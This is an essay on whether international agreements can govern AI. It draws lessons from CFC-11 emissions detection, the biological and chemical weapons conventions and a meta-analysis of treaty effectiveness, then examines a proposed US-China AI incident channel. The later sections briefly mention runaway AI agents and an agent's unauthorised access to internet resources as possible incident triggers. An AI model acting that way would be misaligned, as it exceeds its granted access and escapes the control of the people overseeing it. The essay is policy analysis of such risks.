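By 2010 almost nobody should have been making CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. The gas breaks down at a known rate, so scientists can calculate emissions from air samples. If the atmosphere holds $B$ tonnes, the gas lasts $\tau$ years on average and the total changes by $\Delta B$ in a year, someone must have released

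$$E=\Delta B+\frac{B}{\tau}.$$

If the air holds 5.5 million tonnes of the gas, and the gas has a lifetime of 52 years, about 106,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, emissions that year must have been about 66,000 tonnes. These are round figures, but close to the real ones. Old refrigerators and foam still leak the gas, but those leaks couldn't easily explain why emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year.

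Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from a campaign group had already persuaded 18 Chinese foam companies to admit using CFC-11. The Chinese government increased its inspections, and two studies in 2021 found that both global and eastern Chinese emissions had returned to roughly their earlier levels by 2019.

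None of this had appeared in the treaty's official statistics, because governments supply them. Air samples revealed the violation, but there were too few sampling stations to show where the rest of the increase came from.

AI would be harder to control this way. The American company DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to profit from selling the substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer product to sell that does everything a frontier model does. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and spreads around the world, so distant instruments can measure it. A training run uses a lot of electricity while it lasts, but copying the finished model leaves nothing for a distant instrument to measure.

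### Germs without inspectors, gas with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The negotiators thought these weapons had little military value, and the United States had already given up its own. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then set up a secret programme under a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

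A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft because it thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

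The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments declare their chemical weapons, and inspectors watch them being destroyed and visit chemical factories. By July 2023 the inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,000 tonnes that members had declared. The United States finished last, eleven years after the final deadline. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no member ever has.

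The inspectors had more trouble with chemicals that governments didn't declare. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chlorine and sarin. Russia vetoed an extension of the joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017. OPCW members, who have no veto, suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which had little effect on a government that had already survived years of war and sanctions. In 2025, after that government had fallen, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 suspected sites might remain.

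The treaty with inspectors has the better record, but inspection may not be the only reason. Chemical stockpiles consist of thousands of tonnes of ageing shells, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of theirs. Paul Scharre, whose work appears in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, puts more weight on fear of retaliation. In the Second World War, Germany did not use gas against armies that could retaliate with it, but it murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Scharre also finds that complete bans have done better than complicated limits on use, because both sides can recognise a line like "no gas" without negotiating the details.

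### Two hundred and twenty-four studies

The ozone and weapons treaties are famous, so they may be unusual. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) looked for every study that tried to measure a treaty's effect, and found 224. Such studies typically compare countries before and after they ratify a treaty, or compare members with non-members. Hoffman and colleagues then combined the 82 better-quality studies in a meta-analysis, which converts results to a common scale and averages them.

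Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly didn't. Among the features negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed signs of improving the results. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites this as a reason to doubt that a vaccine-sharing treaty would work without enforcement.

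Research on health agreements has found similar results. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* tested whether the treaty itself had reduced smoking, apart from the policies it recommends, many of which are known to work. Global cigarette consumption was already falling, and the study found no significant change in the trend after governments adopted the treaty. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports the views of officials and other experts in four rich countries on a voluntary code for recruiting foreign health workers. Four years after the code was adopted, most saw no significant change in policy as a direct result. The study explains this using three conditions that Hoffman and a colleague had proposed for an effective agreement: members must have their own reasons to comply, some institution must reward compliance or penalise violations,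 and well-funded groups must push for action.

There are good objections to the pessimistic average. If a treaty reduces harm by $m$ in member countries and by $s$ in the others, a comparison between the two groups finds only

$$m-s.$$

The ozone treaty changed what manufacturers sold almost everywhere, so comparing members with non-members would understate its effect. That comparison is also no longer possible, because every country has joined. The average also gives more weight to treaties that researchers have studied often. The finding on enforcement may partly reflect reverse causation, because governments accept penalties most readily for rules they already expect to follow.

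Even so, the average is a better starting point than one celebrated success for predicting how a new treaty will do. It also fits the ozone case fairly well. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental treaty, but it restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined and paid poorer countries to comply.

### The US-China incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to American controls on chip exports. That November, the two governments nonetheless agreed to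 keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Both became interested in talking again in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed them.

On 20 September in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system for AI incidents. They did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue, with the next round due in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

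They left most of the design open. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but does not mention the channel. As of early December, neither government seems to have reported a separate November round.

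Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement includes this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor it. The limit is also weak by Scharre's standard, because the two governments could disagree about which actions are major. Keeping AI out of nuclear command is a simpler rule, though outsiders can't inspect the software to check compliance.

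The incident channel has a similar definition problem. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range missile, and both knew what counted as a launch. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different triggers for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would fit Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's.

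Triolo also points out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. American federal guidance on such reporting is still voluntary. If neither president knew about the Medicare break-in, a hotline between them would not have helped Australia learn of it sooner.

The channel may still be useful without enforcement, because neither government wants the other to mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. A government would be more reluctant, though, to send an alert that revealed a secret capability. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". The ozone treaty had such a process from the beginning. A joint expert panel with a fixed date for its first report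 would be a modest step toward one.

Chip export controls are the obvious equivalent of the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, but the United States uses them to stay ahead of China, so China has little prospect of getting more chips by cooperating on safety. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because China is developing its own. If that continues, access to American chips will become a weaker incentive.

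### Binding rules and enforced ones

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons when Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons. Robinson had already called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" through The Elders, a group of former leaders, because she thinks voluntary agreements aren't enough. Both signed an appeal for governments to ban the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI and enforce the bans.

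Enforcement matters more than making the rules binding. The Biological Weapons Convention was binding on the Soviet Union the whole time Biopreparat was violating it. The OPCW had inspectors in Syria and the IAEA had them in North Korea, but neither agency could make the government comply.

The politics are also unfavourable. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But both countries have a veto in the Security Council, so a treaty that relied on the council for enforcement would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. A coalition could instead copy the ozone treaty by refusing to sell chips or computing services to countries that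 stay outside. That would put pressure on most governments, but much less on the United States, which designs most of the best chips, or on China if it can make enough of its own.
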